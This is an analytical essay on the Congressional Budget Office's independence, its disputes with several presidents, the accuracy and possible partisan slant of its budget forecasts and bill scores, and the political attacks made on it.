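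The director serves a four-year term that ends on January 3 of the year before a presidential election. A new Congress takes office the same day, so the newly elected majority can choose a director almost immediately, as it can when the present term ends in January 2027. Either chamber can remove a director by resolution, without giving grounds and without the agreement of the other chamber or the president. Congress funds CBO through yearly appropriations, so it can also shrink the office without removing anyone.

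The law protects CBO's right to executive agencies' data more firmly than it protects the director's job. In 2024 Congress specified that agencies must supply data even without a written agreement, provided that CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency would have to.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019) cites press accounts of an informal practice in which the two Budget Committees take turns recommending a nominee and congressional leaders have followed their recommendations. It cautions that such practices can break down. The post can also stay empty when the chambers disagree. Penner left in April 1987, and Robert Reischauer, Rivlin's former deputy, did not take over until March 1989, partly because the chambers disagreed about which candidates could be nonpartisan. Two acting directors ran the office in the meantime.

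Congress has never used a resolution to remove any of the ten directors the Congressional Research Service lists. It does sometimes decline to reappoint a director, as Republicans did with Douglas Elmendorf in 2015. CBO asked for 259 positions for 1976, but the appropriations committees funded 193 because they suspected it of planning too much policy analysis. After inflation, its appropriation in 1989 was about the same as in 1977.

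These weaknesses help explain the rule against recommendations. CBO's 1990 profile suggests that GAO could safely make them because of its size and the long tenure of its head, the Comptroller General. A small office whose director can lose the job in a single vote has much more reason to avoid them.

### Contradicting three presidents

In October 1975 Rivlin accused Gerald Ford's administration of overestimating spending to justify cuts. Because Ford was a Republican and Rivlin a Democrat, his supporters could attribute the criticism to partisanship. They could not do so in 1977, when CBO examined the energy plan of the new Democratic president, Jimmy Carter.

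Carter's administration estimated that his energy plan would cut oil imports in 1985 by 4.5 million barrels a day. Rivlin (1977) put the saving closer to 3.5 million in her testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Alice M. Rivlin*. Two items accounted for nearly all of the difference. CBO expected fewer factories to switch to coal, which lowered its estimate by 600,000 barrels a day. It also attributed only 120,000 barrels a day to a tax credit for home insulation, compared with the administration's 480,000. CBO expected about 24 million households to add insulation by 1985, but only 8 million of them because of the credit. The others would save a further 280,000 barrels a day with or without Carter's plan.

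CBO did not lower all of the administration's estimates. It accepted the one for power stations, and its own estimate for a tax on cars with poor mileage was slightly higher. Rivlin concluded in writing that Carter "may be somewhat optimistic". She was less restrained when she presented CBO's paper to reporters on June 1. Cahill, in *The Congressional Budget Office*, a review of Joyce's book of that name, quotes her as saying that there had been much talk of sacrifice but that "one does not see this" in the plan. The remark was more a judgment of the plan's ambition than an estimate of its effects, and it came close to breaking her own rule.

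The analysis put CBO at odds with the party that controlled both chambers, and therefore controlled CBO's budget and its director's job. Rivlin later listed it among the analyses that distressed political leaders. But committees kept asking for it, and in the first half of June Rivlin presented it to four House panels. Staats (1977), the head of GAO, reported in *Analysis of Domestic Oil Production Possibilities for Meeting National Energy Goals* that his office also considered the administration's projections overly optimistic. Congress eventually passed an energy plan. Cahill thinks that CBO gained nonpartisan credibility by treating a Democratic president as skeptically as it had treated a Republican one.

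Ronald Reagan's administration said in 1981 that it could cut taxes, spend more on defense and still balance the budget by 1984. The 1984 deficit was about $185 billion. Critics called the administration's economic forecast the "rosy scenario", and CBO reworked the president's budgets using less optimistic assumptions. CBO estimated higher deficits than the administration did in eight of the nine budgets for fiscal years 1982 to 1990, by an average of $22 billion. CBO's economic forecasts accounted for almost half of the difference.

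CBO's errors were also smaller than OMB's. CBO's 1990 profile compares the two offices' deficit estimates for 1982 to 1988, leaving out the effects of new laws. CBO was closer in six of the seven years, by an average of $15 billion, and OMB was closer in one, by $1 billion. CBO made this comparison itself, and seven years is a short record, but the difference is large. Penner, who had come from a Republican administration, was CBO's director for most of those years.

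CBO lost some of its influence as a result. Lawmakers occasionally threatened its funding, and Penner recalled that the office had nobody to back up its opinions, so he cultivated reporters and academics. More seriously, by the end of the decade the Budget Committees had switched from CBO's forecast to the administration's for their yearly resolutions. CBO said this was probably because OMB now decided, under the 1985 deficit law, whether Congress had met its targets, and because CBO's gloomier assumptions would have made those targets harder to reach.

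CBO regained part of that role soon afterwards. When the president and congressional leaders agreed on a budget for 1990, they stipulated that Congress would use CBO's scores to enforce the deal. According to the profile, they did so because Congress considered CBO's scores more impartial than OMB's, the two offices rarely differed much, and neither could replicate the other's estimates.

In February 1994, when Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) contradicted Bill Clinton on his health plan. The administration estimated that the plan would reduce deficits by about $60 billion over 1995–2000. CBO's *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* estimated that it would increase them by more than $70 billion. The main difference was in the subsidies for employers, which CBO estimated would be $25 billion higher in 2000 alone.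 CBO expected higher insurance premiums than the administration did, and expected low-wage workers to cluster in the firms that received subsidies.

CBO also said that this gap was small compared with the uncertainty of the projections. It expected the plan to have almost no effect on the deficit in 2004 and thought it might reduce deficits after that. The Congressional Research Service (1994) also called the gap between the two offices relatively small, and both offices had made the same assumption about the plan's limits on premiums. But one estimate showed a lower deficit and the other a higher one, and because of CBO's standing, people took the direction of its estimate much more seriously than CBO did. The Los Angeles Times' *Budget Office Sees Health Plan Widening Deficit* called the estimate a major setback for the president.

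A second decision probably did more political damage. Most people would have bought insurance through regional "alliances", which would have collected compulsory premiums from employers and workers. The administration argued that these payments were private. By precedent, money that the government requires a company to spend does not count as a tax. CBO decided that the premiums belonged in the federal budget because the government would compel people to pay for a government program. Premiums and subsidies together would have reached about $513 billion a year by 2004, nearly 20 percent more than Social Security. Opponents could now call the plan a huge new government program. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator, said CBO had confirmed that the plan required substantial new taxes.

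No later event could have proved this decision right or wrong, the way claims data can test an estimate of take-up. It depended on how CBO interpreted budget precedents, and a careful analyst could have reached the other answer. CBO was relying entirely on its reputation, and it decided despite intense pressure from the White House, including the president and Hillary Clinton.

CBO acquired a reputation for killing bills, which Joyce's book disputes. Joyce concedes that the decision on the alliances helped the plan's opponents, but he puts more blame on Clinton's insistence that Congress adopt his own complete proposal. CBO gained authority, because Clinton treated its estimate as the one his plan had to meet. The day after CBO's estimate, the Los Angeles Times' *Cuts in Health Plan Sought After Big Deficit Prediction* (1994) reported that the White House and its allies were looking for savings,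 and quoted Clinton as saying that they could get "our numbers in harmony with theirs". In May the Senate Finance Committee (1994), under a Democratic chairman, met to hear CBO's analysis of a rival bill.

All three presidents got a less favorable estimate than they wanted. Since presidents tend to be optimistic about their own plans, honest analysts would often disappoint them, but so would analysts who habitually marked down whatever a president sent them. These episodes are good evidence that CBO was independent of the White House, but weaker evidence that its estimates were unbiased.

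### Why Congress kept it

In *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age*, a Brookings paper for the office's fortieth anniversary, Joyce begins his explanation of CBO's survival with its leaders. He credits Rivlin's skilled staff, the rule against recommendations, the office's early willingness to criticize presidents of either party, and a realization in Congress, especially on the Budget Committees, that it benefited from a credible CBO. Edmund Muskie, the Senate Budget Committee's Democratic chairman, and Henry Bellmon, its senior Republican, defended Rivlin when others attacked her.

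Rivlin agreed with all of this in her anniversary speech but said it did not guarantee CBO's survival. Her evidence was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science. OTA had an able director, a highly qualified staff and bipartisan support, but Congress closed it in 1995. She concluded that CBO survived because Congress needs it so badly, since budgeting, unlike science policy, is central to Congress's constitutional power.

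The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and CBO make a good comparison because they were so alike. In 1989 OTA's appropriation was $17.9 million and CBO's was $18.4 million. They also worked on the same bills. OTA published its own *Analysis of the Proposed National Energy Plan* in 1977, and its *Understanding Estimates of the Impact of Health Reform on the Federal Budget* (1994) explained other people's figures. But no committee needed an OTA report to get its bill past a point of order.

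From the early 1980s, CBO estimated what bills would cost state and local governments as well as the federal government. Congress almost always ignored the state and local estimates, even though they came from the same office with the same reputation. CBO explained that they were only informational and did not limit what Congress could do. Congress also wanted scores more than studies, much as the House had expected in 1974, and its demands changed the office. Rivlin had planned to put about 45 percent of the staff in the divisions that studied programs and 20 percent in the one that scored bills. By 1989 the figures were 31 and 36 percent.

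Legislators also need a shared number when they bargain. At the anniversary event, Chris Van Hollen, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, said that he and the Republican chairman had enough to disagree on without fighting over projections.

Still, Congress could have gotten its numbers elsewhere. In the late 1980s the Budget Committees used the administration's forecast because it made their targets easier to reach. They wanted CBO's scores when they had to make a deal with a president whose estimates they didn't trust. That preference depended on the conduct Joyce describes. It seems likely, then, that Congress's need for scores kept CBO open, while CBO's staff and directors gave opposing parties a reason to accept the results. If CBO had played the same procedural role with a partisan staff, each new majority would probably have replaced the analysts, and the minority would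 have ignored the scores.

The committees' protection of CBO fits both explanations. Rivlin told the House committee in 2018 that congressional leaders had protected CBO because they recognized their need for unbiased estimates. Dan Crippen, director from 1999 to 2003, made the point more bluntly to a chairman who was unhappy with a score. The chairman told him that when eating out, he could choose a different restaurant, and Crippen replied that the chairman was part owner of this one.

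Much of this history comes from people with reasons to admire CBO. Joyce, who had worked at the office for five years, drew on interviews with high-level participants in budget debates for *The Congressional Budget Office*. The 1990 profile began as a conference paper by James Blum, a senior CBO official who had been its acting director. The directors' recollections come from a birthday party. These accounts are not always consistent. Rivlin said in 2015 that she had copied OMB's organizational chart, but according to the 1990 profile, CBO put bill scoring and policy analysis in separate divisions so that neither would suffer, and the profile gives OMB as an example of an office where budget work had crowded out analysis.

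The testimony from 1977 and the news reports from 1994 are better evidence, because nobody then knew how well CBO would turn out. Rivlin's argument about OTA also deserves some extra weight, since it reduces her own share of the credit. Cahill mainly criticizes Joyce's book for leaving out Congress's view of CBO. A chairman who voted to fund the office after it gave his bill an unfavorable score could say whether he valued its honesty, needed its numbers or lacked the votes to cut its budget.

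## Checking the record for error and slant

To find out whether CBO's estimates lean toward one party, an auditor has to compare many of them with what the government later spent and collected. The agency's clashes with three presidents do not settle the question.

Almost any single-number forecast will turn out to be wrong, so an auditor needs to know how large CBO's errors are and whether they fall more often on one side. A commentary in RealClearMarkets (2026) called CBO's forecasts "almost always wrong", but that description doesn't give the size or direction of the errors.

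### Measuring error

Suppose Office A overestimates the cost of a farm program by 10 percent and underestimates the cost of a road program by 10 percent. Its mean error, which keeps the plus and minus signs, is zero. Its mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 10 percent. Office B overestimates both programs by 4 percent, so both of its averages are 4 percent. Office B is more accurate, but its estimates are biased upward.

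CBO uses both averages to evaluate its projections of outlays, and it treats the signed one as a measure of "centeredness". It also calculates the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. For example, four errors of 3 percent have the same mean absolute error as errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 percent, but the root mean square error is 3 percent for the first set and 4.6 percent for the second.

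An office's errors can lean in one direction without being slanted toward a party. If Office B adds 4 percent to the cost of everything, both parties' spending bills look too expensive, although the party that proposes more spending is hurt more. With partisan slant, the errors would differ between the two parties' bills or between their years in power.

Over a short period that gap can be very misleading. The table shows seven of CBO's deficit projections, each for the fiscal year after the one under way at the time. The errors come from a list in *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical report by Open the Books, an advocacy group for transparency in government spending.

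| Fiscal year | When CBO made the projection | Error in the deficit, percent of GDP (plus means too high) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2018 | −0.1 |
| 2020 | 2019 | +0.5 |
| 2021 | March 2020 | +3.9 |
| 2022 | July 2021 | +0.8 |
| 2023 | May 2022 | −3.9 |
| 2024 | May 2023 | −1.1 |
| 2025 | June 2024 | +0.7 |

Across the seven projections, the mean error is 0.1 percent of GDP and the mean absolute error is 1.6 percent. CBO overestimated deficits by an average of 1.4 percent of GDP in the first three projections, which it made while Donald Trump was president, and underestimated them by an average of 0.9 percent in the other four, which it made under Joe Biden. Nearly all of this gap comes from 2021 and 2023, when the pandemic and its aftermath produced the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate in CBO's history. A Republican could fairly ask whether the analysts had been harsh on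 Trump and lenient on Biden, but without those two years, CBO overestimated deficits by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP under Trump and 0.1 percent under Biden.

### Forty years of projections

CBO (2026) reviewed its projections for fiscal year 2025 in January and compared them with its longer record.

| Projection for the coming fiscal year | Mean absolute error | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
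| Revenue, 1983–2024 | 6 percent | Too high about as often as too low |
| Outlays, 1993–2024 | 3 percent | Too high about three quarters of the time |
| Deficit, 1985–2024 | 1.1 percent of GDP | Too high about two thirds of the time |

The slant is clearest in the projections of outlays. An earlier CBO evaluation found that 25 of the agency's 32 projections from 1984 to 2015 exceeded actual spending, and that the mean error was an overestimate of 1.7 percent. A fair coin tossed 32 times would land heads at least 25 times in about one of every thousand trials. Errors in neighboring years often share a cause, so the true odds are less extreme, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

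Both parties held the White House and Congress during those years, so the lean is hard to describe as partisan. Interest rates probably explain part of it, because they fell for most of the period and forecasters kept expecting them to recover. CBO made the same kind of error in 2025, when it expected three-month Treasury bills to pay 4.8 percent. They paid 4.2 percent, and CBO overestimated the government's net interest costs by $46 billion.

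The deficit projections are less slanted than the count suggests. From 1985 to 2025, they overestimated the deficit by an average of only 0.2 percent of GDP. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 1.1 percent implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 percent, and the mean of 41 such errors would often be 0.2 percentage points or more from zero by chance.

CBO's projections are less accurate for years further ahead, which matters because most scores cover ten years. They overestimate revenue by an average of 1.2 percent for the coming year and 5.6 percent for the sixth year, according to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*. These errors make future deficits look smaller. Overestimates of spending, which make deficits look larger, seem to have mattered more, since CBO (2024) found that its longer-term projections of federal debt had also tended to be too high.

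CBO reviews the accuracy of its own projections, but some of its rules are strict. Before comparing a projection with the outcome, it adds the estimated effects of laws Congress has passed since, and any mistakes in those estimates count as CBO's errors. It also counts as errors the effects of some executive actions that it never tries to predict. In 2025, for example, the government collected $195 billion in customs duties, against a projection of $76 billion, because the Trump administration raised tariffs. Leaving out customs duties would have cut the error in the 2025 deficit projection from 0.7 to 0.3 percent of GDP. CBO publishes the data behind these reviews, so anyone who distrusts its choices can redo the comparison with different ones.

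Economists outside CBO have also tested its forecasts for bias. In *How Biased Are U.S. Government Forecasts of the Federal Debt?*, Neil Ericsson (2017) examined one-year-ahead forecasts from CBO and the administration for 1984 to 2012. Standard tests, which check for a constant bias, mostly found none. When he used a method that allows the bias to vary from year to year, he found large biases, typically around turning points in the business cycle. Forecasters who are slow to recognize recessions and recoveries would produce that pattern under a president of either party.

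### Comparison with rivals

A forecast's accuracy is hard to judge without other forecasts to compare it with. An error of 6 percent might reflect poor work or a year that nobody could have predicted. If other forecasters missed by as much, the year is the more likely explanation.

Comparing CBO's accuracy with a competitor's is fair only if both forecast at the same time. CBO's June 2024 projection missed the 2025 deficit by 0.7 percent of GDP, and its January 2025 projection missed by 0.3 percent. A competitor that matched CBO's January projection would have looked about twice as accurate as CBO's June projection only because it published seven months later.

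CBO's deficit projections were more accurate than OMB's in the 1980s, but that advantage has since disappeared. For 1992 to 2023, CBO's own evaluation found that its errors for the coming year were similar to the administration's, both on average and in absolute size. Open the Books presents this as a mark against an office that Congress founded to be less biased than OMB. CBO does have no great advantage in near-term accuracy. But optimistic assumptions have little room to skew a projection for the next year, and OMB doesn't publish longer-range projections comparable with CBO's. OMB's estimates may also be better because CBO's exist, as its former staff told Joyce.

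CBO's economic forecasts can be compared with those of private forecasters, who have no budget to defend. The Congressional Research Service (2005) compared forecasts from CBO, OMB and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts, over 1982–2004, using mean error, mean absolute error and root mean square error. CBO (2025) makes a similar comparison with forecasts from as early as 1976 and adds the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. Earlier editions of CBO's comparison found that the forecasters were about equally accurate and tended to make large errors at the same time.

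Comparing forecasts can also show which forecaster is the outlier before anyone knows the outcome. In September 2025 CBO expected the economy to grow 1.4 percent over the year, the Federal Reserve 1.6 percent and OMB 1.8 percent, according to American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*. For later years, Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* found the administration's GDP forecast well above both CBO's and the professional forecasters' median. CBO's agreement with private economists makes a slant toward one party less likely, unless the private economists share it, but it doesn't show that CBO is right, because forecasters read one another's work.

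### Why a single law is harder to audit

All of these tests concern the whole budget, but the political argument is mostly about scores for individual bills. Those scores depend on a baseline that nobody can check against events once a bill has become law.

Suppose CBO projects that a program will cost $100 billion, and Congress passes a law that CBO expects to save $5 billion. The program then costs $110 billion. The law may have added $10 billion, or it may have saved the expected $5 billion when higher enrollment would otherwise have pushed the cost to $115 billion. Because the spending total is consistent with both explanations, an auditor has to estimate what the program would have cost without the law, and that estimate is as open to dispute as the original score.

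Laws also change after CBO has scored them. The Affordable Care Act, which CBO scored in 2010, changed when the Supreme Court ruled on its Medicaid expansion in 2012. Congress later removed the tax penalty for going without insurance and, during the pandemic in 2021, raised the insurance subsidies.

Auditors can check a CBO estimate against results only if the bill becomes law, so the agency's coverage estimate for the 2017 House repeal bill will never be tested. This also skews the sample. Suppose two drafts of a bill would each cost $100 billion, and CBO scores one at $120 billion and the other at $80 billion. If the committee's limit is $90 billion, only the second can pass, and an auditor will later find that CBO underestimated its cost by a fifth, even though the errors on the two drafts averaged zero. Because committees redraft bills until the score fits, auditors should expect to find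 some underestimates among enacted laws even if the scorekeeper is neutral.

### The 2003 drug benefit and the Affordable Care Act

Medicare Part D, the drug benefit that a Republican Congress passed in 2003, is the easiest of the large health laws to check. Medicare had no general drug benefit before it, so nearly all Part D spending resulted from the law. Paragon Health Institute, a conservative research group, compares an initial estimate of about $550 billion for 2006–2013 with an actual cost of about $400 billion, or 27 percent less. Patients switched to generic drugs faster than forecasters had expected, and fewer people enrolled.

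The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed in 2010, is often the leading example of a low score. Open the Books says CBO's 2012 estimate of the cost of expanding insurance coverage, $1.76 trillion, was 123 percent higher "for a decade of policy" than its 2010 estimate of $788 billion. But the 2010 estimate covers 2010–2019, which included only about six years of the main subsidies, and the 2012 estimate covers 2012–2022, which included three more, as Open the Books acknowledges later in its report. The $788 billion is also net of penalties and other offsetting revenue, while the $1.76 trillion is gross.

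A better test uses actual spending, which Open the Books also reports. The subsidies for private insurance and a smaller related program cost $694 billion from 2014 to 2024, compared with the nearly $1 trillion CBO projected in 2014. In most years, enrollment in the subsidized plans was about half of what CBO expected. The Medicaid expansion cost $873 billion, more than the $802 billion CBO had projected. Combined spending was roughly 13 percent below the projections.

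The low total does not prove that CBO's analysis was good. CBO expected twice as many customers as the insurance exchanges got, so it misjudged how people would behave. Some of the Medicaid overrun came from a pandemic law that required states to keep people enrolled, which CBO could not have foreseen in 2014. The comparison also starts from a 2014 projection, which already accounted for the Supreme Court's ruling. Still, an office trying to make a Democratic program look cheap would hardly have overestimated its subsidies by about $300 billion.

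### The Inflation Reduction Act's drug provisions

In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, which made three main changes to Medicare's drug spending. The government would negotiate the prices of some expensive drugs, and manufacturers would pay rebates when their prices rose faster than inflation. A redesign of Part D would cap what patients paid each year and move more of the cost to insurers and manufacturers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that all of the law's drug provisions would save $237 billion over 2022–2031, including $129 billion from these three.

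The $129 billion consisted of $96 billion from negotiation and $63 billion from rebates, less $30 billion for the redesign, according to *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits. The redesign proved far more expensive than that because insurers, who had to cover more of each patient's costs, raised their premium bids, which increased the federal subsidies tied to those bids. Axios (2024) reported that by October 2024 CBO had acknowledged that the redesign would cost $10 billion to $20 billion more in 2025 alone than it had first estimated.

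On July 29, 2026, CBO answered questions from three Republican committee chairmen. Its summary, *Developments in CBO's Projections for Medicare Part D*, explains that negotiation and rebates have saved less than CBO expected and that the redesign has cost significantly more because people are using more prescription drugs. CBO now projects that the three provisions together will increase deficits over 2022–2031. The Federalist, a conservative outlet, took two details from the letter. The government received $136 million in one category of rebates in 2023 and 2024, compared with the $2.3 billion CBO had projected. Insurers expected their annual cost per enrollee to grow 35 percent in 2026, while CBO had expected 5 percent.

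This was a serious error because CBO got the sign wrong on provisions that Democrats had counted as savings, and did so while the score still mattered to the vote.

The chairmen claimed much more. In the House Budget Committee's *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats' Drug Pricing* (2026), Jodey Arrington called the law the major driver of higher Part D spending, "contributing to a $700 billion deficit increase". The release's background notes omit that qualification and attribute the whole $700 billion to the drug provisions. Arrington also added $600 billion for the law's clean-energy tax credits and concluded that it had cost $1.3 trillion more than Americans were told.

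CBO's summary gives no such figure for the provisions. The $700 billion is the increase in CBO's projection of all Part D spending over the next decade, as a second release from the chairmen, EIN Presswire's *Congressional Leaders Get Answers from CBO on Unbudgeted IRA Costs* (2026), describes it. The American Action Forum, comparing baselines from June 2024 and early 2026, puts the increase at more than $600 billion for 2025–2034. Some of the increase comes from the law and some from new drugs, inflation and later changes. Even Paragon, which blames the law for rising costs, reports only that CBO attributes "much of" the increase to it.

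CRFB's figures separate several quantities that the argument runs together:

| Figure | What it measures | Years |
|---|---|---|
| $129 billion saved | CBO's 2022 score of the three provisions | 2022–2031 |
| Nothing to $200 billion added | The same provisions, using CRFB's rough new ranges | 2022–2031 |
| $153 billion added | Part D spending compared with CBO's projection before the law | 2022–2031 |
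| $402 billion added | Part D spending compared with CBO's projection after the law | 2022–2031 |
| About $700 billion added | Part D spending, as the chairmen compare CBO's baselines | The next decade |

The $249 billion difference between the $402 billion and the $153 billion is the reduction in Part D spending that CBO had built into its baseline but that did not occur. Spending is therefore higher than CBO projected it would be without the law, but by much less than the headline revision.

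CRFB also thinks the law's drug provisions as a whole will probably still save money. That conclusion depends on $122 billion in savings that CBO credited to the law for repealing a regulation on drug rebates. The regulation never took effect, so no later data can confirm the savings. If CBO's estimate were exactly right, the total under CRFB's own ranges would fall between a saving of $112 billion and a cost of $88 billion.

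A mistake over units made the letter sound even worse. The House Budget Committee noted that CBO now projects Part D spending of $3,500 per enrollee. Citizens Against Government Waste's *CBO Confirms IRA Drug Negotiations Raised Costs for Taxpayers* presented the same figure as a monthly cost. At $3,500 a month, 50 million enrollees would cost $2.1 trillion a year, more than twice Medicare's total spending in 2025, so the figure must be annual. CBO's baseline, which the Cato Institute quotes, projects a little over $4,000 per beneficiary for all of 2035. The mistake may have come from the chairmen's questions in May, which asked for spending "per member per month".

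The same committee made a similar inference in its own party's favor two weeks later. The House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) credited the 2025 tax law for a $50 billion increase in CBO's estimate of non-tariff revenue. As with Part D, a revision to a total cannot show how much of the change came from one law.

### The charge of a Democratic lean

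Open the Books accuses CBO of bias as well as error. In a summary of its report *Scoring the Scorekeepers*, the group claims that CBO's scoring of major legislation is biased in favor of "Democrat-led tax-and-spend policies". In the full report, it grants that CBO's routine forecasts have been generally accurate and bases its case on four laws passed by Democrats: the 2009 stimulus, the Affordable Care Act, the 2021 pandemic relief act and the Inflation Reduction Act.

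CBO's errors on four Democratic laws cannot show a partisan slant without Republican laws to compare them with. The same errors would appear if CBO underestimated the cost of every large law, whichever party passed it. The report repeats the complaint that CBO overstates the cost of Republican tax cuts but examines none.

Some of the four cases are also weaker than they look. CBO first scored the stimulus at $787 billion and in 2015 put it at nearly $840 billion, an error of about 7 percent. Its estimate for one part, a weekly supplement to unemployment benefits, was much less accurate, rising from $39.2 billion to $64 billion. The case against the 2021 act compares $109 billion for a temporary expansion of the child tax credit with $185 billion for extending it, which was a different proposal. The Inflation Reduction Act is the strongest case, although Open the Books again compares estimates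 for different periods.

A fairer list would include Republican laws. The 2003 drug benefit supports the charge, because CBO's estimate made a Republican program look more expensive than it was. CBO's errors on the 2025 tax law have so far made it look less expensive. CBO first estimated that exempting more drugs for rare diseases from price negotiation would cost $4.9 billion, then raised the estimate to $8.8 billion, according to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group. The law's changes to student loans also saved $23 billion less in 2025 than CBO had projected.

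| Law or provision | Party that passed it | Later figure compared with CBO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug benefit, 2003 | Republican | Cost 27 percent lower |
| Stimulus, 2009 | Democratic | Cost 7 percent higher |
| Affordable Care Act, insurance subsidies | Democratic | Cost about 30 percent lower |
| Affordable Care Act, Medicaid expansion | Democratic | Cost 9 percent higher |
| Inflation Reduction Act, three drug provisions | Democratic | Expected saving became a cost |
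| Rare-disease drug exemption, 2025 | Republican | Cost 80 percent higher |
| Student loan changes, 2025 | Republican | Saved $23 billion less in the first year |

CBO has underestimated the cost of some laws from each party and overestimated the cost of others. But the list is a poor sample because some of its later figures are revised estimates instead of outcomes, the Affordable Care Act entries start from 2014, and it includes only errors that somebody thought worth publicizing. A proper audit would choose laws by a rule, such as including every law above a certain size, before looking at how any of them turned out.

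### The smallest slant an audit could find

Even a proper audit would miss a good deal. Suppose an auditor finds 20 enacted laws from each party and can measure the error in every score. Suppose also that the errors have a standard deviation of 20 percent, so that about two thirds of the scores fall within 20 percent of the party's average error. The auditor calculates the mean error for each party and subtracts one from the other. Chance alone would make the two means differ somewhat, and the standard error measures by how much:

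standard error of the gap = 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 points

By the usual statistical convention, a gap counts as more than luck only if it is at least about twice its standard error. The auditor would therefore usually miss a slant below about 12 points, would detect one of 12 points only about half the time, and would have an 80 percent chance of detecting one of nearly 18 points.

On a law as big as the 2025 tax act, which CBO scored at $3.4 trillion, 12 points is about $400 billion. To have an even chance of detecting a 5-point slant, the auditor would need about 123 laws from each party. Congress passes few laws that are both large and easy to measure, so collecting that many would take decades, during which the analysts, methods and parties would all change. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats every error as independent. One mistaken forecast of drug prices can throw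 off several health scores at once, which leaves fewer than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Comparing CBO with a rival that scored the same bills would help, because some errors come from surprises that no scorekeeper foresees. If the rival's errors were as large as CBO's and had a correlation of 0.9 with them, the differences between the two offices' scores would have a standard deviation of only about 9 percent. With the same 40 laws, the auditor could then detect a slant of about 5.5 points. But the result would show only that CBO leaned relative to the rival, and the rival might be the one with the slant. An auditor could test an AI model for slant by having it score one bill twice under different party labels, but that test is harder to run on CBO's analysts, who usually know whose bill they are reading.

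## Withstanding political attack

An audit that could detect a modest slant in CBO's scores would take decades, so nobody can confirm or refute a charge of bias while the bill in question still matters. CBO's survival therefore depends partly on what disappointed politicians can do to it. They can replace its director, cut its budget, or persuade people to ignore its numbers, but they have had the most success changing the procedures that give those numbers force.

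### Pressure on the director

CBO directors often face the harshest criticism from the party that chose them, because that party is usually the one trying to pass legislation. Douglas Elmendorf, a Democrat, took over in January 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers. In July he told the Senate Budget Committee that the pending health bills lacked the fundamental changes needed to slow federal health spending. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, suggested that Elmendorf run for Congress, and President Obama invited him to the White House along with several other economists. Republicans gladly quoted his testimony. In March 2010 CBO estimated that the final legislation would reduce deficits, and Republicans disputed the estimate. They declined to reappoint him in 2015.

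His successor, Keith Hall, was a Republican choice who had run the Bureau of Labor Statistics under George W. Bush. He led CBO in 2017, when it published its damaging coverage estimate for the House health bill. His term ended on January 3, 2019, but he stayed until June. According to Roll Call's *Sources* (2019), Hall reportedly wanted another term, but Michael Enzi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose someone else. Enzi may have just wanted a change, but a later director could reasonably conclude that an estimate like the one in 2017 does not help with reappointment.

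The replacement, Phillip Swagel, had worked in the Bush administration and had a post at the American Enterprise Institute. Roll Call's *Swagel officially chosen for CBO director, replacing Hall* (2019) reported that Enzi and John Yarmuth, the House Budget Committee's Democratic chairman, announced the choice together. Each party controlled one chamber, so neither could have appointed a director alone.

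Critics have sometimes attacked the staff as well. When Robert Reischauer left in 1995, after Republicans had won both chambers, the Wall Street Journal published a series of opinion pieces that named individual analysts and urged the new director, June O'Neill, whom Republicans had chosen, to replace them. Joyce described the campaign to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, in 2020 and said that no purge followed.

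The bluntest method of attack is to remove the director, which either chamber can do by its own resolution. On January 15, 2026, Cory Mills, a Republican congressman, introduced *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), a one-sentence House resolution. It was referred to the House Budget Committee, and in June the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 still listed the referral as its last action and Mills as its only sponsor. Republicans held the House throughout and could have passed it.

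### The 2017 attempt to abolish the scorers

The most serious attack on CBO's budget came in July 2017, during the fight over repealing the Affordable Care Act. Two Republican congressmen, Morgan Griffith and Scott Perry, proposed amendments to a spending bill that would have abolished the Budget Analysis Division, which produces most of the scores. Griffith's would have eliminated 89 jobs and saved $15 million. Mark Meadows, who led the conservative House Freedom Caucus, suggested that CBO could instead combine estimates from four research groups: the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Urban Institute.

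Averaging several estimates often improves a forecast, and this panel would have included groups from both left and right. But its members would have known how Congress would use their answers. Suppose the four groups honestly estimate that a bill would cost $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and $50 billion, for an average of $30 billion. If the last group dislikes the bill and reports $90 billion instead, the average rises to $40 billion, enough to push the bill over a committee's limit. The other groups would then have a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction. CBO's analysts don't have this reason to exaggerate, because they don't campaign for or against the bill.

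The Concord Coalition, a group that campaigns for balanced budgets, warned in *The Independence and Credibility of the CBO Are Essential* that without one agreed scorekeeper, policymakers would "shop around" for the most favorable score. All eight of CBO's former directors, chosen under both parties, wrote to congressional leaders to object to the attacks on the office.

The House rejected Griffith's amendment by 309 votes to 116 and Perry's by 314 to 107. Democrats held 194 seats, so at least 115 Republicans voted against Griffith's amendment and at most 116 voted for it. The Griffith vote came two months after CBO published an estimate that badly damaged the Republicans' main bill.

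The attack led to a series of House Budget Committee oversight hearings in 2018, including the one at which Rivlin defended the office. It also led CBO to report regularly on its transparency, which added to the work of its analysts, whose ranks critics had wanted to cut.

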